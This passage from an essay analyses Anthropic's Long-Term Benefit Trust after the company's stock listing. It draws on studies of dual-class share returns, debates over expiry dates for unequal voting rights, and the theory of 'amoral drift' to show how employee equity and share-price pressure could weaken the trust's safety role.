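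Bebchuk and Kastiel consider requiring controllers to keep a minimum fraction of the equity, among other remedies. This makes sense for a founder who might otherwise sell nearly all their shares and stay in charge, but for the LTBT it would introduce the conflict of interest that the trust's designers tried to avoid. Bebchuk and Kastiel's disclosure proposals suit the trust better. For example, publishing the trust agreement would show who can discipline the trustees without giving the trust a reason to protect the share price.

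If trustees have no stake, much depends on who they are. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites Hansmann and Thomsen's finding that foundation-owned companies flourish when the foundation's directors identify strongly as "virtual owners" of the business. The chapter describes this as doubtful for Anthropic's trustees, given their one-year terms and the early departures. Longer terms might therefore have some of the effect that people expect from equity.

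### Returns and expiry dates at dual-class companies

If separating votes from ownership usually harmed companies, investors in dual-class stock should have done badly. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) compares the returns on 9,253 companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2024. The returns cover three years from the first day's closing price, or less if a company left the market or listed too recently. The last column shows the return minus that of companies of similar size and valuation.

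| Type of company | Number | Average return | Return relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than the rest, while share structure made little difference outside technology. But Ritter's yearly counts show that nearly half of the dual-class technology companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with about 7% of the single-class ones. The comparison is therefore largely between different periods, and matching companies by size and valuation corrects for only part of this. Founders with the most promising companies are probably also best able to insist on extra votes, and a few huge successes can greatly raise an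 average.

Studies that follow companies for longer are less favorable. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than comparable single-class ones but tend to lose that advantage in the years after listing. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies whose unequal voting rights expire with those whose rights are permanent. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent rights traded at a significant discount to the others. A plausible explanation is that a founder's talents matter less as a company matures, while the founder's power stays the same.

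Lichtenberg notes that large investors have opposed dual-class stock for years. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a listing. Class T has no expiry date, but a seven-year limit would end the trust's board rights in November 2033, regardless of how capable Anthropic's models were by then.

The reasons for an expiry date apply only partly to a trust. Trustees can be replaced without changing the structure, so the LTBT need not decline with any one person's abilities. It was also originally designed to become more secure over time. Morley and colleagues explained that the supermajority needed to override the trustees would grow partly because more powerful technology creates an "increasing need for commitment". But trustees who choose their own successors can become complacent together, and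 investors are right that nobody has to reconsider a permanent arrangement. A scheduled outside review of the trust could address this without automatically ending its powers.

Share prices are a poor measure of whether a mission holder is doing its job. If Anthropic trailed its competitors for a decade, the trust might have wasted investors' money or prevented something terrible, and no one could tell which from the returns alone.

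### Amoral drift

A mission holder can keep all its formal rights and still find them harder to use each year. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called one version of this "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, they argued that a listed company can lose its social commitments even if most of its shareholders share them.

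Suppose a responsibly run company trades at $100 a share, and a bidder who would run it irresponsibly offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might pay $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But if her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, avoiding the expected harm from her sale is worth just five cents to her. She sells, and so do others who reason the same way. The company's board can anticipate this, so it adopts the bidder's profitable policies first to keep the share price up. Hart and Zingales add that many directors think the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, so a board may adopt such policies even without a bidder.

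Their suggested defenses include unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic and OpenAI both have something similar, and a special control right blocks this kind of takeover whether or not its holder owns equity. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that these measures defend the two companies against the wrong people. It focuses on "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own equity and also provide something the company can't do without. Ordinary shareholders can only sell or vote, but engineers can leave, and a cloud provider can withhold computing power, as OpenAI's board had reason to fear in 2023.

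In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Tallarita had already drawn lessons from that crisis. The chapter credits him with first applying the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, he warned that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because these companies need large cash investments.

Anthropic's listing has made the value of its employees' equity much easier to see. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. That averages about $44 million each, although the total may include the founders' shares, and early employees surely hold far more than recent ones. A 20% fall in the share price would cost the group about $46 billion.

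Suppose directors elected by the trust delay a model and Anthropic's share price falls from $83 to $66.40. A recruit promised $10 million in stock must now be given about 151,000 shares instead of 120,000, and raising $50 billion takes 753 million new shares instead of 602 million. In both cases Anthropic must issue 25% more stock, which dilutes the employees and investors who are already unhappy about the delay. Some employees may leave for a competitor whose stock is rising. The trust still elects a majority of the board, but its directors now expect another delay to have similar effects.

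At the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure. He may well mean it, and the money from the listing makes the promise easier to keep for a while. Tallarita told NPR that if safety decisions hurt the bottom line, the stock price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. He also thinks the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a serious dispute. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block it, which makes dissolution harder than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggested. But the company could still face pressure through pay and recruitment while the trust remains in place.

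A stake in the company would not protect a mission holder from financial pressure, because the holder would lose money alongside the staff, suppliers and investors when the share price fell. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is one of the few parties with power at Anthropic that does not lose money in that case. An endowment invested elsewhere would be more useful, since the trust could pay for its own analysis during a dispute, though even a very rich trust could not cover the company's bills or replace its engineers.

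Tallarita concluded, in a passage quoted by Board Agenda, that company governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". A law that imposed the same delay on every AI company would remove much of the pressure, because employees and investors would gain less by moving to a competitor.

The Harvard Law Review chapter also considers tying employee pay and company debt to the mission. A company could grant staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it didn't. It could also issue bonds that turn into stock if it abandons its mission, which would dilute the existing owners and so give them a reason to object. Few investors may want such bonds, and many AI risks could take longer to appear than employees will wait for their pay. Somebody also has to judge whether the company has met its goals, and the chapter suggests an outside body like the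 LTBT for setting safety-linked pay. A mission holder with a large stake would be less suitable, because admitting that the company had missed its safety goals could lower the value of that stake.
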